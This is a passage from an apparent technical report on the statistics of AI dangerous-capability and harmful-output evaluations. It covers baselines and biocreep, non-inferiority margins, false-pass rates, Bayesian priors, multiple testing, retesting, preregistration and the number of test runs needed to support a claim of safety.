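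The card also shows how the wording of a verdict depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes its overall assessment of alignment risk, the risk that a model itself acts against its developer's intentions, as "unchanged" from the previous two assessments. In the same sentence, it says the risk is higher than for models released before Mythos Preview.

One rule in Anthropic's policy guards against creep. The company must publish a new risk analysis when a model is "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed publicly. The reference is the most capable of those models, and it stays the same when Anthropic releases others without an analysis, so several small improvements will eventually add up to a significant one. The protection would weaken if Anthropic published a brief analysis after each improvement, each arguing that little had changed since the last.

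### Marginal risk and total risk

Some developers also compare their models with other companies'. Reflection AI, for example, rated Beam against similar open-weight models. The April 2025 revision of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company relax its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

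There is a good case for measuring marginal risk, the risk that one release adds to what already exists. A company controls only the risk it adds. If attackers can already download an equally helpful model, withholding the new one prevents little harm and denies everyone else its benefits. With a baseline fixed in 2023, every new model would fail once free tools had passed the limit, even a model that added no risk, so the baseline would no longer help anyone choose between releases.

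Marginal risks do not add up to the total risk. If two companies release equally dangerous models on the same day, each can truthfully claim that its model adds almost nothing because the other exists, even though together they have created the whole increase. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay ahead of the other developer's limits the damage, but the least careful company still influences how much protection everyone else provides. Comparisons with competitors also assume that the other model will remain available. That is nearly certain for open weights, but a company can withdraw a model it hosts or add safeguards to it.

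The public bears the total risk, and governments need to know it when deciding, for example, how strictly to screen orders for synthetic DNA. Evaluators should therefore report both total and marginal risk. A low marginal risk can be a reason to release a particular model if attackers can use the comparator without safeguards. But it is a poor reason to conclude that the model is below a capability threshold, because the threshold describes what the model can do, regardless of what other models can do.

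### Keeping a fixed reference

Drug regulators have a simple defence against biocreep. FDA officials told GAO that after a drug is approved through a non-inferiority trial, later trials will most likely keep using the original comparator unless the newer drug has proved superior. *A victim of its own progress*, an article on migraine drugs, similarly recommends basing margins at least partly on the comparator's own placebo trials.

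The equivalent for AI is a frozen reference arm, a group that always works with the same old tools. Anthropic already uses such a reference in its CB-2 threshold, a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Evaluators don't have to deny anyone a treatment, as they would with a placebo group. For tests of a model alone, the arm is also easy to run, because evaluators can rerun an archived model whenever they change the software or the grader.

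A frozen reference arm is more expensive in trials with human participants, because the trial needs an extra group and someone has to preserve the old model and block newer tools. Even with the tools held constant, the reference will drift in ways that nobody can prevent. Websites now contain text and instructions written with AI, and participants in 2026 may have learned biology from a chatbot.

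A cumulative margin limits the total increase over the reference instead of the increase at each step. If the total may not exceed a factor of 2 over five releases, dividing it equally gives about 1.15 per release. Testing each step separately would take roughly 25 times as many participants per trial as testing with the full margin of 2, because the logarithm of the margin is a fifth as large. Comparing each model directly with the frozen reference allows the full margin to be used, so it needs far fewer participants.

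A cumulative margin will eventually run out, and a harmless upgrade may then fail because earlier models used it up. The developer would have to add safeguards, or whoever set the margin would have to raise it. This is inconvenient, but it means that someone has to decide openly to accept more risk. If several companies share one margin, they also need a rule for dividing it, or the first to release will use most of it.

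Developers can't run a large human trial for every model, and Anthropic has found that stronger models appear before long laboratory studies finish. Developers can instead run periodic recalibration trials against the frozen reference and use quicker comparisons in between. Suppose the last trial gave an upper bound of 1.6 on uplift over the reference, and the cumulative margin is 2. If quicker tests show that the next model multiplies uplift by at most 1.2, the combined bound is 1.6 × 1.2, or 1.92, and the model passes. Another increase of the same size would take the bound to 2.3, so the developer would need a new trial before that release. Multiplying the two upper bounds is cautious, but it assumes that a gain on the quicker tests implies a similar gain for people using the model. Each new trial should check that assumption.

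A recalibration trial can also include several generations at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* takes a similar approach to finding the shortest effective course of treatment. It compares all the lengths in a single trial, which avoids the biocreep that can arise when researchers test ever shorter courses in turn, each against the last. An AI version might have four groups, using the frozen tools, current search, the previous model and the new model. It would measure marginal and total uplift under the same conditions, but would need about twice as many participants as a two-group trial.

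## Error rates and confidence levels

Even a sensitive test with a suitable baseline will sometimes give the wrong verdict by chance. A type I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, and a type II error is failing to reject a false one. If the null hypothesis is that the model gives no uplift, missing a dangerous model is a type II error. If the null hypothesis is instead that uplift is at least the margin, missing a dangerous model is a type I error, or false pass, and a type II error is a false alarm.

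The labels matter because researchers usually hold type I errors to a stricter limit. The FDA's general guidance on trial statistics gives the conventional limits as 5% or less for type I errors and 10% to 20% for type II errors. It adds that type II errors are usually the greater concern in tests for side effects, because the null hypothesis in those tests is normally "no difference". Reversing the null hypothesis applies the stricter limit to the more dangerous error.

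### The 2.5% convention

A 95% confidence interval leaves out 5% of the probability, half at each end, and only an error at one end can produce a false pass, so the false-pass rate is 2.5%. The FDA prefers one-sided tests at half the usual two-sided level because this matches the intervals that researchers publish. The EMA also wants the two halves to be equal. An interval that left out 1% at one end and 4% at the other would still be a 95% interval, but it could allow a false-pass rate of 4%.

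The 2.5% pass rate applies to a model whose true uplift equals the margin, and more dangerous models pass less often. Suppose that 20% of people succeed without a model, the margin is 15 percentage points and each group has 50 people. A model with a true uplift of 25 percentage points would pass about once in a thousand trials.

The choice of false-pass rate can determine whether a model passes. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the upper bound on the ratio of success rates was 2.62 at a false-pass rate of 2.5%. It would have been about 2.2 at 5% and about 3.8 at 0.5%. If the margin had been a ratio of 2.5, the models would have passed at 5% but not at 2.5%.

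The 2.5% significance level is a convention. The FDA allows the level to depend on how plausible the hypothesis was beforehand and on the consequences of the result. Both considerations also apply to dangerous capability evaluations.

### Two proposals for AI trials

Two sets of recommendations for AI trials give different levels, but both use the ordinary null hypothesis, so neither level is a false-pass rate.

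| | Null hypothesis | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | No uplift | False warning, 5% | Missed danger, at most 5% at the smallest uplift of concern |
| *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* | No effect | False claim of an effect, 0.5% | Depends on the trial's size |
| Non-inferiority comparison | Uplift at least the margin | False pass, 2.5% | False alarm, often 10% to 20% |

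Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm, so they ask for 95% power instead of the usual 80%. This is a clear improvement, although setting both error limits at 5% implies that the two mistakes are equally bad. Achieving the planned power also depends on the planning assumptions. Active Site planned for 90% power, but its trial had far less because so few people finished. A non-inferiority comparison would still limit false passes in that case, provided that the method for calculating the interval works with so few successes.

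The stricter level of 0.5% is for new claims that AI has some effect. *Principles and Guidelines* justifies it on the grounds that the field is young and early false positives would set bad precedents. That is sensible for a claim that AI makes office workers more productive, but in a safety test it makes warnings harder to issue. If a model raises success from 20% to 35%, a trial with 200 people per group would miss the effect about 7% of the time at the usual 5% level and about 27% of the time at 0.5%.

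An evaluator could keep the strict significance level and reverse the null hypothesis, so that "this model is below the margin" becomes the claim that needs strong evidence. The strict level would then protect the public by limiting the chance that a model above the margin passes.

### Working back from the stakes

A false-pass rate is the chance that a dangerous model passes. But people who rely on a pass want to know the chance that a passing model is dangerous, which also depends on how likely the model was to be dangerous before the test.

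Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 models tested exceed the margin. At a false-pass rate of 2.5%, five of them pass. If the test has 80% power, 640 of the 800 acceptable models pass too. Five of the 645 passes are false, or about 0.8%. In general,

share of passes that are false = πα / [πα + (1 − π) × power]

where π is the prior chance that the model exceeds the margin and α is the false-pass rate. To keep this share at or below a target q, the evaluator needs

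α ≤ q(1 − π) × power / [π(1 − q)]

For a target of 0.5%, this gives a false-pass rate of about 1.6%. Keeping 80% power at the stricter 1.6% level would take about 13% more participants.

Evaluators can set the target by comparing the harm from the two mistakes. If a false pass does L times as much harm as a false alarm, passing a model is worthwhile only when the chance that it exceeds the margin is below 1/(1 + L). A target of 0.5% therefore corresponds to L = 199. If L were 1,000, the target would be about 0.1% and the false-pass rate about 0.3%.

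However, the share of false passes is an average over clear and narrow passes. Suppose, for simplicity, that every dangerous model is exactly at the margin and every acceptable model has the uplift at which the test has 80% power. With the same 20% prior, a result that only just passes leaves about a 5% chance that the model is dangerous, roughly six times the average for all passes. An evaluator who cares about each release should consider how far the upper bound falls below the margin, as well as whether it does.

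The prior is the hardest number to agree on. The table uses 80% power throughout.

| Prior chance of exceeding the margin | Share of passes that are false at a 2.5% rate | False-pass rate needed for a 0.5% share |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.2% | 7.6% |
| 20% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 3.0% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% |

Nobody has a long record of comparable models whose true uplift later became known, so the prior probability that a model is dangerous can't come from counting past cases. Earlier models are a poor guide because each new one is usually more capable. Developers also gain from a low prior. A developer who puts the probability at 5% and a critic who puts it at 50% could accept the same trial and still disagree about whether a pass is enough evidence of safety.

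This is a good argument for fixing the false-pass rate, which people can check without agreeing on a prior. But a single rate doesn't account for differences between models, and one that beats experts on most biology tests deserves more suspicion than a small one that fails them all. One compromise is to collect priors from several informed people before the trial and set the rate using the highest prior that seems reasonable. If that prior is 50%, the trial would need about 55% more participants than it would at the usual 2.5% rate.

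### Bayesian analysis

In a Bayesian analysis, the evaluator starts with a prior probability distribution for the success rate or the uplift and updates it with the data. The resulting posterior distribution gives the probability that the model exceeds the margin.

If a model fails all 30 tasks in a test and the margin is a 10% success rate, the result is inconclusive because the upper end of the ordinary 95% interval is 11.6%. The table shows the results under three priors.

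| Prior distribution | Chance of exceeding 10% before the test | After 30 failures |
|---|---|---|
| All success rates equally likely | 90% | 3.8% |
| The same, plus 10 failures by an earlier model | 31% | 1.3% |
| The same, plus 9 failures and 1 success by an earlier model | 70% | 7.4% |

If a pass requires a probability below 2.5%, the model passes only with the second prior. A single success by the old model in its ten tasks would reverse that verdict. Using the old results also assumes that the new model is no better than the old one at these tasks, which is close to what the test is meant to determine.

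The first prior puts a 90% chance on the model being over the margin before anyone has tested it, even though the prior looks neutral. A prior that treated success rates of 0.1%, 1% and 10% as about equally plausible would give a very different starting figure. The FDA's draft guideline *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026) similarly warns that a prior with little information on one scale can imply unintended beliefs on another.

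A Bayesian analysis can still give a decision-maker useful probabilities when the result is inconclusive. Hong and colleagues' combined analysis of the Active Site trial gave an interval from 0.69 to 2.35 for the uplift on the core tasks. By a rough calculation from that interval, the chance that the models more than doubled success is somewhat under 10%, and the chance that they more than tripled it is under 1%. The first probability is still too high for a pass at a twofold margin.

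#### What drug regulators accept

The FDA's draft describes three ways to define success in a Bayesian trial. A company can adjust the required probability until the type I error rate is the usual 2.5%, with the non-inferiority margin as the threshold. It can instead interpret the posterior probability directly, if the prior accurately reflects what people knew beforehand. Or it can choose the rule that minimises expected loss, as in the calculation with L above.

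With a direct interpretation, the FDA suggests simulating many trials and counting how often a positive conclusion is correct. This is the same measure as the share of true passes. The company must fix and justify the prior before the trial, and show what happens if the prior is wrong. A prior that relies more on outside data needs stronger justification.

The FDA has accepted some analyses of this kind. Its 2022 approval of Rebyota, a treatment for recurrent gut infections, relied on a main trial whose analysis included data from an earlier, smaller one. But both trials tested the same product against a placebo, whereas results from an older AI model are more like data from a different drug.

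Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, stresses that the FDA allows companies to use Bayesian methods, but that they also need explicit success criteria, well-justified priors and a check on how the design performs. European regulators have gone less far. In its *Concept Paper for the Development of a Reflection Paper* (2026), the EMA acknowledges that its position on Bayesian methods in confirmatory trials is unclear. One open question is what to do when borrowing outside data prevents a company from controlling the type I error rate. The EMA plans to publish a draft position in September 2027 and a final one in June 2028.

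For AI, the adjusted version is the safest starting point because it keeps the limit on false passes. Evaluators can also publish posterior probabilities under several priors, including one that assumes the model is dangerous. The FDA describes "skeptical" priors for drugs when closely related ones have failed, and such priors are also warranted for a model whose predecessor only narrowly avoided crossing a threshold.

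#### Likelihood ratios

An evaluator can also publish a likelihood ratio, such as Kaur's factor for clean runs, and let readers apply their own priors. Getting no harmful output in 520 runs is about 14 times as likely with a model whose rate is 0.5% as with one whose rate is 1%. A reader who initially gave the higher rate a 20% chance should now give it about 2%, and one who started at 50% should now give it about 7%.

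One harmful output in the 520 runs would still favour the lower rate, by a factor of about 7, because a model with the higher rate would produce about five on average. The result depends on the rates being compared. With rates of 0.005% and 0.01%, 520 runs with no harmful output barely help to distinguish them, while a single harmful output favours the higher rate by nearly two to one. For very rare behaviour, an evaluator learns much more from seeing it once than from hundreds of runs without it.

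### Passing every test

Developers who test for many capabilities don't need to correct the false-pass rate when they claim that a model is below the margin on every test, although testing many hypotheses usually increases the chance of a false result. If the model exceeds any margin, the claim can be made only if the model passes a test it should fail, which happens at most 2.5% of the time. Requiring it to pass the other tests as well cannot increase that rate.

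Statisticians call this the intersection-union principle. *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn* (Berger and Senn, 2014) contrasts it with methods that combine tests in the opposite way, where each test needs a stricter level to keep the overall rate at its target. The FDA likewise holds that the type I error rate does not rise when a drug must succeed on every main outcome in a trial.

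Each test has to keep its own 2.5% limit, even if a developer asks for looser tests in return for having to pass them all. With two independent tests, each at a level of about 16%, a model over both margins would pass both only 2.5% of the time, but a model that is dangerous in cybersecurity and harmless in biology could pass both almost 16% of the time.

Requiring a model to pass every test causes more false alarms. If a safe model has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent tests (80% power), it passes all ten only 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰). With 90% power on each test, it passes all ten 35% of the time. For a safe model to have an 80% chance of passing all ten, each test needs about 98% power, which takes roughly twice as many participants or tasks as 80% power.

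Real tests overlap, so a model that passes one virology test is more likely to pass another, and the true figure is probably higher than 11%. The same calculation applies when drug makers have to show in several studies that two versions of a drug behave alike in the body. In *Probability to pass multiple studies ?*, a discussion among specialists in such studies, one contributor notes that twelve studies with 85% power should all succeed only about 14% of the time, but he had seen far fewer failures than that implies. One possible reason is that the products were more alike than the companies assumed when planning the studies.

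Evaluators can also cut the number of tests. The FDA suggests choosing one main outcome or combining several measurements into a summary. Evaluators could combine five tests of the same virology skill into one score with one margin. Combining biology and cybersecurity scores would be a mistake, because a low score in one could hide a dangerous score in the other.

#### When to correct for multiple tests

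A correction for multiple tests is necessary when passing any one of them is enough to support a claim. Suppose a developer tests ten capabilities, each at the 2.5% level, and plans to remove the safeguards for each capability on which the model passes. If the model exceeds all ten margins and the tests are independent, it has a 22% chance of passing at least one. A Bonferroni correction lowers the level of each test to 0.25%, which keeps that chance at or below 2.5%.

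In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use the reversed null hypothesis, that a model's success rate is at least the safety threshold. They derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for testing several capabilities at once. The Simes test is less strict than Bonferroni because it considers all the p-values together. With three capabilities and a 2.5% significance level, it compares the smallest p-value with 0.83%, the next with 1.67% and the largest with 2.5%, and it rejects the joint null hypothesis if any of them is at or below its cutoff.

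Suppose the p-values are 1.0%, 1.2% and 1.5%. None is below Bonferroni's limit of 0.83%, so the model passes on none of the three capabilities. The Simes test succeeds because 1.2% is below 1.67%, but by itself it shows only that the model is below the margin on at least one capability, not which. Identifying them requires an extension such as Hochberg's procedure, which here would pass the model on all three. The Simes test also requires the p-values to be independent or related in certain ways, whereas Bonferroni works however they are related.

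The same problem arises when evaluators analyse one trial in several ways and report whichever analysis gives a pass. If they don't want to choose one analysis in advance, they can require a pass on all of them.

When the null hypothesis is "no uplift", correcting for multiple comparisons suppresses warnings, as in OpenAI's 2024 study. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore recommend lenient corrections and reporting uncorrected p-values as well. When the null hypothesis is that uplift is at least the margin, correcting makes it harder to pass, so a lenient correction would favour the developer.

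### Trying again after a bad result

A developer whose model doesn't pass may want to repeat the test. The table shows the chance of at least one pass in several independent attempts, for a model exactly at the margin and for a safe model with an 80% chance of passing each time.

| Attempts | Model at the margin | Safe model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 80% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 96% |
| 5 | 12% | More than 99.9% |
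| 10 | 22% | More than 99.9% |

Developers have a reason to try a second time, because most safe models that didn't pass the first trial will pass the next. If a developer reports only the pass, readers can't tell that the false-pass rate was twice the stated one. A larger second trial doesn't solve this. In the discussion of drug studies, the same contributor notes that regulators accept a larger repeat of an inconclusive study, but he calls it a fallacy to think that the larger size removes the extra risk of error.

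Combining the attempts is better. In an invented example with 100 people per group and a 15-point margin, success rates in the first trial are 20% without the model and 33% with it. The uplift is 13 points, with an interval from 1 to 25, so the result is inconclusive. In a second trial of the same size, the rates are 20% and 23%. The interval runs from −8 to 14, so the model passes. Together, the trials give an uplift of 8 points with an interval from 0 to 16, which is still inconclusive.

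Combining the data still leaves the false-pass rate above 2.5% if the developer would have stopped after passing the first trial. With two equal trials, it is about 4%. Sequential designs, which the next section covers, account for repeated looks at the data. A simpler option is to divide the 2.5% in advance, for example by allowing up to five attempts at 0.5% each.

Requiring two passes has the opposite effect from allowing two attempts. For decades the FDA usually wanted two successful trials of a new drug. Prasad and Makary (2026), in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, calculate that requiring two trials instead of one cuts the chance of approving an inert substance from 250 in 10,000 to 6 in 10,000. They still announced that one trial with supporting evidence would become the FDA's default, because researchers now understand much better how drugs work and can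 draw on other evidence. They also note that several trials with the same poor design can all be wrong.

A second evaluation by another team, with its own tasks and graders, would be valuable before a high-stakes release, since evaluators seldom have an equally good explanation of why a model should be harmless. Running the same script twice would add little. Requiring two passes would lower a safe model's chance of passing from 80% to 64%, unless both tests were larger.

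Retraining a model and testing it again is legitimate, because the new version may really be safer. The developer should still disclose the earlier results. If a developer tests twenty slightly different versions, all exactly at the margin, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will pass, even though it is no safer than the others.

### Fixing the plan in advance

These error rates hold only if the evaluators follow a plan they made before seeing the results. The plan should state the margin, the false-pass rate, the main analysis, the number of attempts and how to combine several tests.

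The EMA rarely accepts a failed superiority trial as a non-inferiority trial, partly because the comparator and the way of handling dropouts may suit only the original question. Investigators may also have taken too little care to prevent protocol deviations that make the groups look alike. An uplift trial that was designed to detect an effect and found none has the same weaknesses when used as evidence for a pass.

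Evaluators can plan to test more than one margin, for example a twofold margin first and then, only if the model passes, a margin of 1.5. Each test can use the full 2.5% error rate, because a false pass at the stricter margin requires a pass at the looser one. If the model is better than expected, evaluators can make the stronger claim without having chosen the margin to fit the results. The EMA allows such sequences if the company specifies them beforehand and includes them in its plan for multiple tests.

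Sample size is harder to leave open. The FDA's guidance allows researchers to recalculate it during a trial if events are rarer than expected, as long as they don't look at which group had them. The EMA now warns that even this can substantially raise the type I error rate in a non-inferiority comparison, and it wants companies to avoid recalculating unless they use methods that control the error. Evaluators would want to add people in a case like Active Site's trial, which had nine successes instead of the dozens its planners expected, and they should decide how to do so before recruitment begins.

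Preregistration means depositing a dated plan with someone else before collecting data. Public registration could reveal sensitive details of a biological test, so Vaccaro and colleagues propose that national AI safety institutes host a secure version with restricted access. Independent experts would review the methods before the trial starts. The institute could also hold any margin that is too sensitive to publish and later confirm that the margin had not changed.

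*Principles and Guidelines* notes that preregistration gives weak protection against selective reporting if researchers don't disclose the outcomes. It also asks for an independent party to confirm that the plan was complete before data collection and that the code produces the published results. It reports that in the social and behavioural sciences, 74% of reanalyses of the same data reached the original conclusion, but only 34% closely matched the original estimate. An upper bound just below the margin could easily move above it under another reasonable analysis.

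A strict plan could also stop evaluators from using a better elicitation method that they discover halfway through. Evaluators should therefore be free to add any tool or prompt that might raise the dangerous capability score, and report the higher result, but a change that might lower the score should require a new registered test. The registry should list every evaluation that a developer starts, including abandoned ones, so that outsiders can count how many attempts came before a pass.

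## How many test runs a pass requires

Once evaluators have fixed a margin and a false-pass rate, they can calculate how many runs they need. In the simplest case, the one-sample test, a model works alone and, to pass, must succeed in a smaller fraction of its attempts than the margin p₀.

### The zero-success rule

Suppose that a model's true success rate is exactly p₀ and that its runs are independent. It fails one run with probability 1 − p₀ and all n runs with probability (1 − p₀)ⁿ. If evaluators pass only models that fail every run, this is the false-pass rate. To keep it at or below α, they need

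n ≥ ln(α) / ln(1 − p₀)

| Margin p₀ | Runs at a 5% false-pass rate | Runs at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 36 |
| 5% | 59 | 72 |
| 1% | 299 | 368 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,688 |

At a 5% false-pass rate, the number of test runs needed to pass is about 3 divided by the margin, which statisticians call the rule of three. The examples below use 5%, as Kaur does. The 2.5% rate from earlier sections requires about 23% more runs.

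A 59-run test is the smallest that can support a pass at a 5% margin, but it often fails to pass models that are well under the limit. A model with a true success rate of 1%, a fifth of the limit, passes only 55% of the time. The remaining results are inconclusive rather than failures, because one success in 59 runs gives an upper bound of 7.8% but is still compatible with a true rate below 5%.

A longer test can allow a few successes and still keep the false-pass rate at 5%.

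| Successes allowed | Runs | Chance of passing at a true rate of 1% | At a true rate of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% | 55% |
| 3 | 153 | 93% | 63% |

Evaluators have to choose a row before they start. If they plan for 59 runs, see one success and then extend the test to 93, a model exactly at the margin passes 7.5% of the time instead of 5%.

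### Intervals for small samples

These figures come from exact binomial calculations. Many AI evaluations instead use the normal approximation, which adds a multiple of the standard error to the observed rate. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this usually makes the error bars too small when there are fewer than a few hundred test items. In a safety test, that makes a false pass more likely.

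| Result | Upper bound, normal approximation | Upper bound, exact |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 13.9% |
| 1 of 20 | 13.0% | 21.6% |
| 1 of 100 | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| 5 of 100 | 8.6% | 10.2% |

In the first row, the approximation would pass the model at any margin, even after a single run. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed results, has the same flaw, since resampling 20 failures produces only failures. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulates many methods on small evaluations and warns against bootstrap intervals below 100 items. His software reports no statistics below 15 items. An exact interval is a simple default for a safety claim. It can be wider than necessary, but the extra width leads to false alarms rather than false passes.

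### Repeated runs on the same tasks

The zero-success rule assumes independent runs, but evaluators often break this assumption by running a model several times on each task. A model that has failed a task nine times will probably fail it a tenth time, so the tenth run adds little evidence.

The usual measure of how similar the results of repeated runs on the same task are is the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if two runs on the same task are no more alike than runs on different tasks, and 1 if the model solves each task either always or never. With m runs per task, evaluators divide the total number of runs by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, to find the equivalent number of independent runs. For 40 tasks with ten runs each and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 5.5, so the 400 runs provide as much information as about 73 independent runs.

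A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) reports correlations between 0.30 and 0.77 for AI agents run up to 64 times per question on GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. The table shows how many independent runs 400 runs are equivalent to over this range.

| Tasks × runs per task | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
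| 400 × 1 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 100 × 4 | 211 | 160 | 123 |
| 40 × 10 | 108 | 73 | 52 |
| 10 × 40 | 31 | 20 | 13 |

Mustahsan and colleagues therefore recommend using as many tasks as possible before repeating any. This is hard in dangerous capability evaluations because an expert can need weeks to write and check a good task, whereas repeating one takes only computing time.

When every run fails, the results don't vary, so ρ must be estimated from another source. Suppose all 400 runs fail. Treating them as independent gives an upper bound of 0.75%, while treating them as equivalent to 73 independent runs gives 4%. Kaur notes that the design effect is only an approximation here and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the success rate vary from task to task. With a correlation of 0.5, that model gives about 2.5%. An evaluator who knows nothing about ρ can assume the worst and count only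 the 40 tasks, which gives 7.2%. The result would pass at a 5% margin under the first three calculations but not under this most cautious one.

Tasks can resemble one another too. In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) studied school mathematics problems generated from templates by changing names and numbers. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a model's score typically varied by 2.7 percentage points from one draw of problems to another. With ten variants from each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only about half the time. Programming tasks from the same software project were much less alike, with a correlation of about 0.03, but 40 tasks from two projects still gave only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

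Qiu also found that results from ten earlier systems on the programming test predicted a typical new system's loss of precision quite accurately. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could estimate ρ from earlier models in the same way, though models that failed nearly every task would be of little use.

How much repeated runs help also depends on whether the claim is about the particular tasks in a benchmark or a wider population of tasks. Ye (2026) draws this distinction in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*. Ye cites a study of code evaluation in which the ordinary confidence interval was about twice as wide as it should have been for the first kind of claim and about half as wide for the second. A developer who writes 40 hacking tasks usually wants to make the second kind of claim, about hacking in general.

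Evaluators also need to report what they counted. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but counted prompts. Readers can estimate that the share of prompts with such a response is between 0.3% and 3.1%, but they can't work out the share of responses that were this harmful, which is closer to what users would experience.

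### Stopping early

A test with a fixed number of runs wastes some of them when the answer becomes clear early. Sequential tests let evaluators check the results after every run without raising the false-pass rate. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test. The evaluator chooses an acceptable success rate in addition to the margin, then tracks how many times more likely the results are at that rate than at the margin.

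Suppose the margin is 5% and the acceptable rate is 1%. The ratio starts at 1. Each failed run multiplies it by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, and each success divides it by 5. The model passes if the ratio reaches 20. A model whose true success rate is at or above the margin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of passing, however long the test continues.

A model that never succeeds passes after 73 runs, compared with 59 in the 59-run test, but a success now adds only about 40 runs instead of failing the model. A model with a true success rate of 1% eventually passes, after about 122 runs on average, whereas a fixed test needs 181 runs to pass it 96% of the time. In practice, evaluators would also set a limit on the number of runs, or a low ratio at which they give up.

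Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive exact fixed-size tests and a sequential test for claims that a capability is absent. They report that the sequential test needs up to 40% fewer runs on average when the model lacks the capability. They also applied their methods to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations had too few runs to support the policy claims that accompanied them. Supporting those claims would require more data, even with more efficient testing.

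Evaluators have to choose the acceptable rate in advance, which is a weak point of the method. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), which discusses sequential tests for automated driving, criticises this choice as arbitrary even though it strongly affects how much testing is needed. In the example above, an acceptable rate of 0.1% would let a model with no successes pass after 60 runs, but each success would add about 79 runs. A rate of 2% would require 97 runs without a success, and each success would add about 30. The false-pass rate stays at or below 5% in every case, so a poor choice wastes runs but does not make the test less safe.

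The ratio can also be read as a gambler's winnings. Someone who starts with $1 and plays fair games has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, whatever the betting strategy. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) applies this idea to audits in which people choose each test case and decide when to stop as they go, often with only 10 to 50 cases. This approach is better suited to finding failures than to supporting a claim of safety. An auditor who picks each task after seeing the earlier results may drift towards tasks the model can't do, and if the model fails many of those in a row, that would not show that its average success rate is low.

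### Rates too low to test

Kaur audited eight published test suites, most of which measure how often a model gives harmful answers. If the harmful-answer rate of concern is 1%, the zero-success rule requires at least 299 prompts, which seven of the eight suites have. None has enough for a rate of 0.1%. A model with that rate would have a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used suite, and a 12% chance on the largest suite, which has 2,100 prompts.

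Evaluators would need about 3,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in the harmful rate from 1% in one model to 0.5% in another. The eight suites had between a 15% and a 59% chance of detecting this difference.

These calculations use each suite's size and assumed harm rates, so they do not rank the suites by quality. Two of the suites don't measure harmful answers directly, since one tests whether models refuse harmless requests and the other consists of multiple-choice questions. Kaur assumes that the prompts are independent, and similar prompts would make the results worse.

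Kaur then considers when harms are too rare for benchmarks to be useful. Suppose that evaluators can do at most 100,000 independent runs, and that they want a clean result to be at least twice as likely from one model as from another with double the harmful rate. If the higher rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000, a clean result can't meet this standard. Kaur argues that for rarer harms, developers should rely on other evidence instead of asking for bigger benchmarks.

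The minimum number of runs depends on the standard, and would be half as large if the comparison were with a model that never causes the harm. 100,000 clean runs would still be useful because they put an upper bound of 3 in 100,000 on the rate of harm. Whether that is low enough depends on how often people will try. In a million attempts, a rate at that bound would produce about 30 successes.

Most developers are far from this limit. Among nine public documents about leading models, Kaur found only one result that gave both the number of harmful cases and the number of trials, and it didn't report how strongly the trials were correlated. Developers could report all three figures without running more tests.

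### Estimating rare behaviour with fewer runs

Rare events matter because people use popular models billions of times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small open models 313 harmful requests without using jailbreaks. Llama 3.1 8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. After 10,000 random samples per request, 74% of the requests had produced at least one harmful answer. For the safest of the five models, the share rose from 0.3% to 18%.

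Sampling every request 10,000 times takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this version, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. A harmful answer that is 1,000 times as likely from the altered model counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer. With 500 samples, they could estimate rates near 1 in 10,000.

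This is a large saving, but the method does not replace the zero-success rule. If the altered model never produces some kind of harmful answer that the original occasionally gives, the estimate will be too low, and the error will not be visible in the data. The method also needs access to the model's internals. A rate measured for one wording of a request may not apply to another, because Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites could change the rate by several orders of magnitude.

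Another approach estimates the probability of a rare event by breaking it into steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, find prompts that produce mildly bad behaviour, then search near them for worse behaviour, and multiply the probabilities of moving from each level to the next. Four steps with a 10% chance each give a probability of 1 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations, but they tested for overlong and repetitive answers, which are easy to score by degree. A dangerous capability test would need a similar measure of how close the model came to succeeding. They also stress that the result describes a model together with an artificial set of prompts, and does not estimate how often the behaviour will occur in use.

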